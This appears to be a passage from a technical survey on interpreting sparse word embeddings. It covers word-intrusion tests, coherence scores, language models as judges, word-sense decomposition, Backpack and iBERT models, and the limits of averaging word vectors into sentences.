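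A likely cause is the choice of dimensions. High-variance dimensions have some words with extreme values, which may give them clearer top words than a random dimension. Musil and Mareček found related evidence when they used the language model GPT-3.5 as the judge. The model did better on dimensions that were the strongest dimension for more words (correlation 0.65).

If high-variance dimensions are easier to read, Faruqui and colleagues' comparison favoured the sparse codes, because it tested a smaller share of their dimensions. For GloVe, they tested the top 25 of 3,000 sparse dimensions and the top 25 of 300 dense ones. For the multilingual vectors, they tested 25 of 960 sparse dimensions and 25 of 48 dense ones.

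The codes also differed between the studies. Faruqui and colleagues tested codes with positive and negative values and 500 to 3,000 dimensions, and averaged the results over four inputs. Subramanian and colleagues used 1,000 dimensions and describe SPOWV as non-negative. Because the choice of dimensions, codes, inputs and judges all changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the results. Isolating the effect of the choice of dimensions would require giving the same judges both high-variance and random dimensions from the same codes.

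### A test with a much larger vocabulary

Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, tested SPINE against their own method, SINr, which builds sparse vectors directly from text. SINr builds a network of words, linking those that occur together, with stronger links for more frequent pairs. An algorithm then finds communities, which are groups of words with many links to each other. Each community becomes a dimension, and a word's values show how its links are distributed across the communities. For example, a word with 60% of its links to a cooking community and 40% to a finance community would have nonzero values in only those two dimensions.

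SINr's values are easier to follow than SPINE's because SINr computes them from counts of how often words occur together, without using dense vectors. It is harder to explain why the algorithm drew a community's boundaries where it did.

The test used French news articles with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, whereas SPINE was originally trained on 15,000 frequent words. Each item had three top words and one intruder, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The intruder "sealing" is easy to spot among "suffrage", "ballot box" and "legislative", but "fortune" is harder to spot among "law", "death" and "penalty".

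Prouteau and colleagues sampled 200 dimensions from SPINE and from each of two versions of SINr. Their judges were 19 master's students in language technology who, unlike the judges in the earlier studies, could say that they were unsure or saw no intruder. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer, calculated from the paper's cumulative figures.

| Answer | SPINE, 1,000 dimensions | SINr, 22,807 dimensions | SINr, 4,708 dimensions |
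|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder without hesitation | 36 | 31 | 35 |
| Hesitated between the intruder and another word | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Thought all four words belonged together | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Chose a wrong word | 14 | 18 | 12 |
| Hesitated between two wrong words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Saw no connection between the words | 19 | 14 | 15 |

SPINE scored 36%, down from 75% with word2vec vectors in English. Some of the drop comes from the answer format, because the students didn't have to guess. If everyone who was unsure had picked at random among the words they were considering, SPINE would have scored about 51%, and the two versions of SINr about 47% and 52%. The rest of the drop may come from the vocabulary. Prouteau and colleagues kept every word that occurred at least ten times, so rare words could be among the top words.

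SINr did about as well as SPINE, though the sampling may have helped SINr. The test was more likely to include SINr dimensions with more active words, while every SPINE dimension was equally likely to be included.

The larger version of SINr also had the most items in which all four words seemed to belong together. Because it has 22,807 communities, several may cover similar themes, so a top word from one could fit in another. The answer then counts as a failure to find the intruder even if the dimension is readable.

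### Scoring dimensions without human judges

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic coherence scores, which measure how closely a dimension's top words are related. A common one, normalised pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words $a$ and $b$ occur in the same text with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

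Here $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares of texts that contain each word, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both. The score is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that only occur together. If two words each occur in 1% of texts and both occur in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, so their score is 0.33. A dimension's coherence is the average score over all pairs of its top words.

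Samadi and colleagues used a simpler score to choose the settings for their biomedical embeddings. They summed the cosine similarities between a dimension's top words, measured in the original dense vectors. A dimension scores high if the dense embedding already places its top words close together, whether or not a person would see the connection.

Researchers can use coherence scores to choose settings, but an intrusion test on the result is then no longer independent evidence. Both measures use only a dimension's top words and give high scores when those words are closely related. The dimension with "villages", "hamlet", "villagers" and "village" would do very well on both, although three of the four are forms of the same word. Tuning for coherence can therefore favour narrow dimensions, and a reader would need more of them to describe the same vocabulary. SPINE was tuned for coherence,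 which may explain some of its lead over SPOWV in the intrusion test.

A less circular check compares dimensions with categories that people drew up beforehand. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) proposed this partly because the intrusion test gives only a yes-or-no verdict on each dimension. Samadi and colleagues used it because they had trouble finding enough people with the medical knowledge to act as judges. They took 93 categories, with 62 words on average, from a large medical dictionary. If category $j$ contains the set of words $S_j$, of size $n_j$, its score on dimension $i$ is

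$$IS_{ij} = 100 \times \frac{|S_j \cap T_i(\gamma n_j)|}{n_j}$$

where $T_i(m)$ is the set of the $m$ highest words on the dimension and $\gamma$ sets how far down the list to look. With $\gamma = 1$ and a category of 50 drug names, a dimension with 10 of those names among its top 50 words would score 20. The method does the same for the lowest words, keeps the best score over both ends and all categories, and averages over dimensions.

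The dense vectors scored 8.6 for GloVe and 9.6 for skip-gram, somewhat less than SPOWV and about half as much as SPINE. The order is the same as in the crowd workers' test, although the measure and subject area are different. Both sparse methods were tuned in the same way.

The category score is also limited because it only counts meanings that are on the list. Musil and Mareček found a dimension for the surnames of famous people called David. A person can easily name that dimension, but few lists of categories would include it.

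### Language models as judges

Musil and Mareček also gave the intrusion test to language models. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors on the One Billion Word collection and compared the original axes with those of independent component analysis (ICA). For each dimension, they tested the words with the highest values and those with the lowest, which made 1,024 items. People found the intruder in 31% of items with the original axes and 42% with ICA. GPT-3.5 scored 28% and 46%, and GPT-4 scored 27% and 51%.

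The same axes scored best with the models as with people, but the percentages aren't directly comparable. GPT-3.5 tended to pick words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček presented each item five times, with the intruder in a different place each time, and required at least three correct answers. Random guessing would pass this test about 6% of the time.

The position of the odd one out still affects newer judges. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model looked for the odd one out among five stretches of protein. Its accuracy was 28% when the odd one came first and 40% when it came last. Always putting it in the same place could therefore make the score too low or too high.

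Paulo and Belrose made the most detailed comparison with people. They studied sparse autoencoders trained on the internal vectors of SmolLM2, a small language model. Because these vectors depend on context, the test used five short passages instead of five words, four that activated the dimension and one that did not. Researchers usually evaluate such dimensions using descriptions written by a language model, but this test does not require descriptions.

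Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges and averaged 65% over 56 dimensions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, close to the correlation of 0.87 between the two judges on a smaller set. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, agreed less well with the human scores (0.64, on a slightly different measure of correlation).

The two human judges mostly scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that Claude wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. The result supports using strong models to rank dimensions by readability, but two judges who know the subject well may not represent other readers.

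### What the top words leave out

In SPINE's test, crowd workers saw only the four highest-scoring words out of 15,000 on each dimension. A dimension may be active for hundreds of other words, and a classifier also uses their middling values. The test therefore couldn't show whether people can interpret the degrees of membership that SPINE allows.

Paulo and Belrose tested weak activations as well as strong ones. They divided each dimension's activations into ten equal groups by strength and took the four activating passages in each test item from the same group. Human accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and 65% overall. It was lower for the weakest activations but still well above chance. Testing only the strongest activations would therefore have made these dimensions look more readable than they are.

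In other items, all five passages activated the dimension, but one came from a different strength group. Llama 3.1 70B found the weakest passage among the strongest ones 51% of the time. Its accuracy at finding a strong passage among weak ones was at best around chance and sometimes as low as 13%. Strength evidently carried some information, but the dimensions didn't behave like simple scales from less to more.

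The intrusion test measures whether a dimension groups several words sensibly, which is only one way for it to be readable. In an embedding with a separate dimension for every word, each dimension has a perfect name, but only one word has a value above zero. The experimenter would have to fill the other three places among the top words arbitrarily, and the judges could only guess which word was the intruder.

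In signed embeddings, a large negative value can affect a classifier as much as a large positive one, so both ends of a dimension matter. Musil and Mareček found that ICA dimensions are usually readable at only one end. If judges guessed randomly at the other end, their overall accuracy of 42% would mean about 64% accuracy at the readable end. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the high ends of SPOWV's signed dimensions.

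The test also evaluates each dimension separately, so an embedding with fifty dimensions for baseball could get a perfect score. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) points out that topic models lacked any human test of whether topics differ from one another, and proposes one called topic word mixing.

A reader who wants to understand a word's whole vector must also combine its active dimensions. *Sparser is better* (Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué, 2023) suggests aiming for about ten active dimensions per word, based on psychological studies of how many features people list for a word and how many items they can hold in memory. Researchers working on question-based embeddings similarly count the questions a reader has to consider, and call this number cognitive load.

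Guillot and colleagues tested the effect of such a limit by keeping only the largest values in each SPINE and SINr vector and setting the rest to zero. Scores on word-similarity tests held up down to about 50 active dimensions, and SINr's improved. At ten, the scores fell but remained well above zero. They didn't ask people to interpret the shortened vectors, and they name a test for whole vectors as a next step.

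The practical argument for readable dimensions is that they help people understand what a model does. One way to test this would be to show people a classifier's weights and the top words of its dimensions, then ask them to predict its decisions on new texts. None of the word-embedding intrusion studies described here did this. Someone who finds the intruder recognises the remaining words as a group, but may still be wrong about which further words activate the dimension or how strongly.

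The closest evidence comes from language models. If people or other models understood the dimensions of a sparse autoencoder, their predictions of its activations could replace the real ones while the language model runs, with little loss in performance. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

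## Words with several senses

Many common words have several senses. "Tie", for example, can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. To represent such a word well, an embedding has to separate the senses so that a reader can recognise each one in the vector. It also has to show which sense applies in a particular sentence.

SPINE sometimes puts a word's senses on separate dimensions. In its codes for word2vec, the three strongest dimensions for "remote" have top words such as "villages" and "huts", "mountainous" and "hilly", and "button" and "click". The first two fit a remote village, and the third fits a remote control. Subramanian and colleagues note that a word's strongest dimensions often correspond to different senses. In the codes for GloVe, however, the three strongest dimensions for "remote" are all about places, with top words such as "territory", "wilderness" and "terrain".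 The remote-control sense may be present on a weaker dimension, but a reader who checks only the strongest ones would miss it.

However, like any static word vector, SPINE's code can't show which sense of a word applies. For "remote", the village and button dimensions are active in both "a remote village" and "the remote needs new batteries".

### A word's vector as a sum of its senses

SPINE gets one dense vector per word and no information about senses. If its code for "remote" separates two senses, the dense vector must already have contained both in some form. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that it contains them as a weighted sum:

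$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

The weights are non-negative. The vector $v_{\text{tie1}}$ is the hypothetical vector the clothing sense would get if someone marked the sense of every "tie" in the text and trained a separate vector for each sense.

The argument starts from a simple model of how text comes about. Each short window of text has a topic, represented by a random vector $c$, and word $w$ appears in the window with probability proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$. Arora and colleagues prove that, under this model, a word's vector depends linearly on the words around it:

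$$v_w \approx A\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n} \sum_{u \in s} v_u \;\middle|\; w \in s\right]$$

In words, take every window $s$ of $n$ words that contains $w$, average the word vectors in each window, average the results over all windows, and apply a linear transformation $A$ that is the same for every word. The weighted sum follows directly. If "tie" means clothing in 60% of its occurrences, the overall average is 60% of the average for the clothing windows plus 40% of the average for the rest, and a linear transformation preserves these proportions. For a word with two senses that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times,

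$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{s_1} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{s_2}$$

Earlier sections used an invented embedding with "cat" at (4, 3) and "car" at (−3, 4). Suppose "jaguar" means the animal in three quarters of its occurrences and the car brand in the rest, and that these senses have the same vectors as "cat" and "car". The vector for "jaguar" is 0.75 × (4, 3) + 0.25 × (−3, 4) = (2.25, 3.25). Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with "cat" but only 0.32 with "car". The rarer sense has little effect on similarity, although its vector has a weight of 0.25 in the sum.

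The vector alone doesn't reveal its parts, because (2.25, 3.25) is also 2.25 × (1, 0) + 3.25 × (0, 1), and infinitely many other sums. To find the right one, Arora and colleagues use the fact that different words share topics. The clothing sense of "tie" occurs in the same kind of text as "shoe" and "jacket", so one basis vector can serve all three. They therefore apply sparse coding to the whole vocabulary at once:

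$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w$$

where $\eta_w$ is the reconstruction error and at most $k$ of the coefficients $\alpha_{w,j}$ may be non-zero. SPOWV discourages active dimensions with a penalty, whereas this method sets a fixed limit. Arora and colleagues call the basis vectors $A_j$ atoms of discourse. They used about 2,000 atoms and allowed each word five. With a higher limit, the additional coefficients were often too small to tell from noise.

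The atoms for "tie" have these nearest words:

- "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat"
- "season", "teams" and "winning"
- "scoreline", "goalless" and "equaliser"
- "wires", "cables" and "wiring"
- "operatic", "soprano" and "mezzo"

Clothing and drawn matches both appear, but two atoms are about sport, and the opera atom is a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two atoms of a word are often wrong. Nearly every word gets five atoms, however many senses it has, so a reader can't count a word's senses by counting its atoms.

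Most coefficients were non-negative although nothing required it, and repeated runs from different starting points found largely the same atoms. Both results are better than one might expect from SPOWV. Arora and colleagues removed about 100 atoms that had no clear meaning.

To test whether the method recovers the right senses, Arora and colleagues devised a "police lineup". They took 200 words with a total of 704 senses and described each sense by eight related words. A program is given one of the words and 20 of these descriptions, and must pick out the word's true senses. When it picked four, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as non-native speakers of English. With vectors from Murphy and colleagues' non-negative sparse embedding, these figures were 25 and 28 points lower. Because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in a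 dictionary, the program also used the full word vector, so the result isn't a test of the atoms alone.

### Does the sum hold for real text?

Bhattarai and colleagues reject this approach in their paper on the Tsetlin machine autoencoder. They write that the assumption of linearity doesn't hold for real-world data, so the coefficients are hard to understand. As evidence, they cite *Geometry of Polysemy* by Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2016).

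Mu and colleagues call their model non-linear because of how it represents sentences. They find the few directions in which a sentence's word vectors vary most, instead of averaging the vectors. These directions form a subspace, the equivalent of a line or plane in 300 dimensions. Four directions captured at least half of the variation in almost every sentence they examined, compared with an expected 20% for as many random words as the sentence contained.

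Mu and colleagues then looked at where these subspaces meet. "Typhoon" has one sense, and its vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the subspaces of the 14,829 contexts in which it occurs, compared with 0.31 for random contexts. For "crane", the subspaces of contexts about birds roughly meet in one direction and those of contexts about machines in another. To sort contexts by sense, their algorithm uses this pattern. It starts with a random direction for each sense, assigns every context to the nearest direction, recalculates the directions, and repeats. It can then assign new sentences to senses in the same way.

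None of these experiments tests whether the vector for "crane" equals a weighted sum of its senses. That could be true even if the bird and machine directions both exist. Mu and colleagues object that Arora and colleagues' use of a shared set of atoms limits which senses their method can find. They give the example of "on the air", where their own method picks up the sense of a live broadcast. This criticism is fair, and Arora and colleagues also call the atoms too coarse, but it doesn't show that linearity fails.

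Arora and colleagues provide better evidence. In one test, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word, and trained a vector for it. They then compared this vector with the one the theory predicts, a weighted sum of the original words' vectors. With 10 pairs, the average cosine similarity for GloVe was 0.91, and the squared error was 29% of the predicted vector's squared length. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity fell to 0.77 and the error rose to 51%. The sum is therefore a useful approximation, but far from exact. The random pairs also have unrelated meanings, while the senses of a real word often overlap.

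For a test on real words, Arora and colleagues built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in the dictionary WordNet, then measured how close the word's own vector was to the nearest weighted sum of these sense vectors. The average cosine similarity was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding. A random vector would reach only about 0.1 for a word with three senses. However, dictionary entries use words related to the one they define, so the word's vector should be fairly close to the sense vectors anyway. The test also allows any weights, including negative ones, so it doesn't check whether they match how often each sense occurs.

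Under the theory, each coefficient is the share of a word's occurrences that belong to one sense. This doesn't work perfectly in practice because, as with "tie", one sense can be split between two atoms, and some atoms correspond to no sense.

Researchers have since applied the idea of a sum well beyond word senses. *From superposition to sparse codes* lists the work of Arora and colleagues among the forerunners of sparse autoencoders for language models. Researchers in that field use the term "superposition" when a network represents several features as a sum in the same dimensions.

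### Using the atoms to choose a sense

The atoms only separate a word's senses, but Arora and colleagues add a step that chooses between them. For word $w$ in context $c$, the probability of atom $a$ is

$$p(a \mid c, w) \propto \frac{p(a \mid w)\; p(a \mid c)}{p(a)}$$

The word's coefficients give $p(a \mid w)$, the similarity between the atom and the surrounding words gives $p(a \mid c)$, and $p(a)$ is how common the atom is overall. Suppose the animal and car atoms are equally common, and "jaguar" occurs in a sentence about engines that fits the car atom nine times better. The animal sense then has a weight of 0.75 × 1 and the car sense a weight of 0.25 × 9, so the car sense has a probability of 75% even though it is rarer. Readers can inspect each part of this calculation, although the similarity comes from dense vectors.

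One test comes from a 2010 competition in the SemEval series. For each word, a program must group about 40 short texts by sense. Its two scores are the V-measure, which tends to rise with the number of groups, and the F-score, which tends to fall, so a comparison between programs is fair only if they produce the same number of groups.

| Method | Groups | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | 2 | 6.1 | 58.55 |
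| Mu and colleagues | 2 | 7.3 | 57.14 |
| Arora and colleagues | 5 | 11.5 | 46.38 |
| Mu and colleagues | 5 | 14.5 | 44.07 |

Each method leads on one measure, so neither is clearly better. (Arora and colleagues' text describes the result for two groups the other way round.) In a second test, people rated the similarity of about 2,000 pairs of words, each shown in a sentence. Taking the sentence into account raised the rank correlation with these ratings only a little, from 0.622 for ordinary skip-gram vectors to 0.637 for Mu and colleagues' method and 0.652 for Arora and colleagues' method.

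### Senses in clauses

Bhattarai and colleagues criticise SPOWV and SPINE for being unable to distinguish meanings that depend on context. Their own embedding has the same limitation. "Heart" is linked both to "went AND hospital" and to "woman AND love", so a reader can recognise a medical and a romantic use. But "heart" has only one row of weights, and both clauses contribute to it whatever sentence the word appears in.

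A reader could choose a word's sense in a sentence by checking which of the word's clauses are true of that sentence. For example, "She went to hospital with a weak heart" satisfies "went AND hospital" but not "woman AND love". This might not work well in practice, because the clauses come from sets of 25 merged texts. A single sentence contains far fewer words, so often none of a word's clauses would be true of it. Bhattarai and colleagues did not test choosing a sense for a word in a sentence.

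An earlier Tsetlin machine did identify word senses, but it was a classifier and didn't produce embeddings. In *Interpretability in Word Sense Disambiguation using Tsetlin Machine*, Yadav, Jiao and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model for each ambiguous word on sentences labelled with the correct sense. Each sense has its own clauses, which can include negated words. The clauses that are true of a sentence vote for or against their sense, and the model outputs the sense with the most votes.

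They tested four of the 20 words in a standard dataset. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, that count every sentence equally. The last row is calculated from the four above it.

| Word | Senses | FastText | FastText with pretrained vectors | BERT | Tsetlin machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | fruit, company | 96.3 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| java | computing, place | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
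| spring | water, season, device | 86.9 | 92.5 | 97.4 | 90.8 |
| crane | machine, bird | 87.9 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| Average | | 92.5 | 96.2 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

The Tsetlin machine scored higher than FastText without pretrained vectors on all four words and came within about two points of BERT on average. It fell furthest behind on "spring", the only word with three senses. Yadav and colleagues say that four words are enough to show the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but the scores vary so much from word to word that including the other 16 words could change the overall result.

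Yadav and colleagues found that each clause also contains words that got there by chance. They therefore collect all the clauses that voted for a sense, count how often each word appears in them, and treat the most frequent words as the explanation. For a sentence about Steve Jobs holding an iPhone, the model correctly chose the company, and "not tree", "not fruit" and "not cherries" were prominent in the count. These make sense as evidence against the fruit, but a person would more likely point to "iPhone".

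The method also needs labelled sentences for every ambiguous word, which makes it hard to extend to a whole vocabulary.

### Sparse codes for each occurrence

Contextual embeddings avoid the problem of having one vector per word because a transformer computes a new vector for each occurrence. Gábor Berend's *Sparsity Makes Sense* (2020) uses sparse versions of these vectors for word sense disambiguation. Such a sparse code can activate different dimensions for "remote" in "remote village" and "remote control". *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (2023) aligns sparse contextual representations across languages for the same task. The choice of sense depends on the transformer, so a reader may be able to interpret the active dimensions but not trace why they are active.

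### Backpack language models

Backpack models separate the readable part from the contextual part by design. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give every word several fixed vectors, called sense vectors, and let a transformer decide only how much weight each one gets. If $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense vector $\ell$ of the $j$-th word in a text, the representation at position $i$ is

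$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

where the weights $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ are never negative. The model predicts the next word from $o_i$ with one more linear step and a function that turns scores into probabilities. One version of word2vec, which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours, is the special case with a single sense vector per word and equal weights.

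A person can read a sense vector by multiplying it by the output weights, which shows how much it raises or lowers the score of every word in the vocabulary. For "science", one sense vector raises the score of "fiction", another raises "replication" and "citation", and a third raises "experiments" and "rats". Hewitt and colleagues stress that these senses are aspects of how a word helps predict others, not dictionary senses. The senses are numbered, and a sense with a given number tends to play a similar role for different words. Sense 3, for example, mostly predicts the next piece of text, such as "cutter" after "pizza".

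The weights aren't probabilities of senses either. Take a Backpack with two sense vectors per word, written $r_1$ and $r_2$ for "remote" and $v_1$ and $v_2$ for "village". After "remote village", the representation might be

$$o_2 = 0.8\,r_1 + 0.2\,v_1 + 0.1\,r_2 + 0.9\,v_2$$

The weights for each sense number add up to 1 across the words, not across the senses of one word, so the model doesn't select between $r_1$ and $r_2$. Here $r_2$ has little influence because "village" has most of the weight for sense 2.

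Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks in three sizes, each with 16 sense vectors per word. They compared each Backpack with a standalone transformer the same size as the part of the Backpack that computes the weights. The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters and its transformer counterpart had 124 million. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was almost equal (20.1 and 20.2). The Backpack was better at predicting final words that depend on distant context (37.5% against 34.9%) but worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%), and it took longer to train to the same level.

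Using more sense vectors per word improved perplexity in a medium-sized model with half the usual training, from 38.6 with one vector to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. But more sense vectors also mean more parameters and more sets of weights, so the gain doesn't show that separating meanings was necessary.

The main practical advantage is that changing a sense vector has a predictable effect in every sentence. For professions such as "CEO" and "nurse", one sense vector tended to carry much of the word's association with a gender. In a limited test, shrinking this vector greatly reduced the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Hewitt and colleagues also edited the vectors for "MacBook" so that the model associated it with HP instead of Apple. The weights on the sense vectors still come from a transformer with 124 million parameters, so a person can see how much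 a sense vector contributed to a prediction but can't easily see why it got that weight.

*Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the same architecture to Chinese text, with characters in place of words.

### iBERT

Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, turn the Backpack into an encoder, a model that reads a whole text in both directions and produces an embedding instead of the next word. Each word or piece of a word has eight sense vectors. A text's embedding is a weighted average over its words, and the model can also weight the eight senses by how strongly the text activates them. If $o_i^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of sense $\ell$ at position $i$, the weight of the sense is

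$$\pi_\ell = \frac{\exp(S_\ell / \tau)}{\sum_m \exp(S_m / \tau)}, \qquad S_\ell = \sum_i \big\|o_i^{(\ell)}\big\|$$

A very large $\tau$ weights all senses equally, and a $\tau$ close to zero keeps only the strongest one.

Anand and colleagues first trained the model to fill in missing words in web text, then trained it on sets of three texts, only two of which shared a style. For comparison, they trained a BERT model on the same data. The table shows results for training on synthetic examples of 40 styles, with texts of up to 128 tokens. It gives accuracy for recognising a style and for distinguishing opposite styles, such as formal and informal. The authorship column shows how well the embeddings indicate whether two texts have the same author, where guessing would score 50.

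| Model | Recognising a style | Distinguishing opposite styles | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 31.6 | 91.5 | 60.6 |
| iBERT, equal weights | 37.5 | 92.3 | 60.9 |
| iBERT, strongest sense only | 28.5 | 88.7 | 59.0 |
| iBERT, graded weights | 38.3 | 92.8 | 58.2 |

iBERT is clearly better at recognising a style, though it has 171 million parameters and BERT has 150 million. The version that keeps a single sense per text would be the easiest to read, but it did worse than BERT on all three tasks. When Anand and colleagues trained only on texts labelled by author, accuracy on opposite styles fell to 27.5% for BERT and to 8% or less for iBERT.

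iBERT's senses correspond to writing styles more than to the meanings of ambiguous words. Anand and colleagues labelled them after training by checking which styles activated each one most. One sense responds to humour, sarcasm and metaphor, another to missing capitals and misspellings, and another to the passive voice and contractions. The experiments cover style and authorship, so they can't show whether iBERT would separate the two uses of "remote". Anand and colleagues call the model interpretable by design, but only the division into eight parts is fixed in advance. The embedding is still a dense vector whose individual numbers have no stated meaning.

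Anand and colleagues removed one sense at a time to check that each sense controls its own styles. After each removal, they measured the cosine distance from texts with a given style to the centre of the texts with the opposite style. A large drop in this distance means the removed sense had helped to tell the two styles apart. The table shows four of the eight senses, with percentages calculated from the average distances.

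| Sense removed | Distance for its own styles | Distance for other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Missing capitals and misspellings | 1.333 to 0.469 (−65%) | 0.414 to 0.324 (−22%) |
| Humour, sarcasm and metaphor | 0.563 to 0.310 (−45%) | 0.412 to 0.299 (−27%) |
| Passive voice and contractions | 0.326 to 0.237 (−27%) | 0.452 to 0.271 (−40%) |
| Determiners and certainty | 0.353 to 0.328 (−7%) | 0.488 to 0.347 (−29%) |

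Anand and colleagues conclude that removing a sense has little effect on other styles. For the four cases in the last column, they report average changes of between −4.3% and 8.7%, where a positive figure means a drop. These figures are smaller because they average the percentage changes of the individual styles, so increases and decreases cancel out. If one style's distance falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the percentage changes average zero, although the average distance has fallen by 41%. Measured by average distance, three of the eight senses, when removed, affected other styles more than their own.

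## Combining word representations into phrases and sentences

Most applications need a vector for a whole sentence or document, so they have to combine the vectors of its words. The usual recipe is to average them, as Subramanian and colleagues did when they tested SPINE on sentences and news posts. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, write the average for a text $X$ of $|X|$ words as

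$$z = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{w \in X} v_w$$

*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) notes that this simple rule works very well but has "inherent deficiencies".

Averaging also keeps a linear classifier easy to follow. The classifier's score for a text is the average of the scores it would give each word alone, plus a constant, so a reader can list what every word contributed. But a word gets the same score whatever surrounds it. Iyyer and colleagues give the example "You'll be more entertained getting hit by a bus", which such a classifier could wrongly label positive because of the word "entertained".

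### Why a linear score on averages fails at negation

Suppose a linear classifier should give positive scores to "good" and "not bad" and negative scores to "bad" and "not good". Let $g$, $d$ and $n$ be the dot products of its weights with the vectors for "good", "bad" and "not", and let $b$ be its constant. The single words require

$$g + b > 0 > d + b, \quad \text{so } g > d$$

and the two phrases require

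$$\frac{n + d}{2} + b > 0 > \frac{n + g}{2} + b, \quad \text{so } d > g$$

Both can't be true, so no such classifier exists.

The proof makes no assumption about the vectors, so it applies to dense word2vec vectors as well as sparse codes, in any number of dimensions. Giving "not" a larger weight in the average doesn't help, because $n$ still adds the same amount to both phrases. The problem therefore comes from averaging fixed vectors, not from sparsity.

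A non-linear classifier can classify "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" correctly. In an invented embedding with "good" at (1, 0), "bad" at (−1, 0) and "not" at (0, 1), the average for "not good" is (0.5, 0.5) and the average for "not bad" is (−0.5, 0.5). If $x$ and $y$ are the two numbers in the average, the score $x(1 - 4y)$ uses multiplication to let the second dimension reverse the effect of the first. The score is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad", −0.5 for "not good" and 0.5 for "not bad".

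Iyyer and colleagues added non-linear layers between the average of the word vectors and the classifier, which raised accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 83.6% to 86.3%. A network that combined words according to the sentence's grammatical structure reached 86.9%. But the extra layers make the decision harder to explain, because the effect of each dimension depends on the values of the others and can no longer be described by a single weight.

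### Word order

Even a non-linear classifier can't use information lost in averaging. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, and so do "good, not bad" and "bad, not good".

Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*. They generated sentences such as "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping" and trained a small neural network to answer questions about them from their embeddings. One question was whether a given noun referred to the person performing a given action. Another was whether a given verb was negated in a sentence with two verbs and one "not". Each question had 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

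The table shows the percentage of correct answers for averaged word2vec vectors and for three networks that read the words in sequence. These networks are older than transformer sentence embeddings.

| Sentence embedding | Do both words occur? | Which comes first? | Who performs the action? | Is the verb negated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word2vec | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
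| Skip-Thought, one direction | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| InferSent | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The averages preserved information about which words were present better than any of the sequential networks did, but they were close to chance on everything else. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the averages' 55% accuracy on word order to a slight bias in the examples. An earlier study had found 70% accuracy on word order with averages, which should be impossible if the answer depends on the sentence alone. Ettinger and colleagues think the classifier in that study probably exploited typical word orders in the language, such as "cat" coming before "mouse" in a sentence about chasing.

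The sequential networks did very well on negation. Ettinger and colleagues suggest they may have done this by linking "not" to the next verb. They did much worse at identifying who performed the action, and InferSent did no better than averaged word vectors. A model that reads words in order may therefore still fail to represent how they relate.

### Sparse words, dense sentences

Sparse vectors have a further problem with averaging. A dimension of the average is usually active if it is active for any of the words. If a share $p$ of the dimensions is active for each word and the words overlap at random, the expected share for $m$ words is

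$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

SPOWV's codes for GloVe have about 9% of their 3,000 dimensions active. For a ten-word sentence, the formula gives an active share of $1 - 0.91^{10}$, or about 61%. A reader would have about 1,830 active dimensions to examine for the sentence, compared with about 270 for a single word. At twenty words, the share rises to 85%. Even with ten active dimensions per word out of 1,000, the limit that Guillot and colleagues suggest aiming for, a ten-word sentence would have about 96 active dimensions.

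Positive and negative values can cancel in signed codes, but they rarely cancel exactly. Non-negative codes can't cancel at all.

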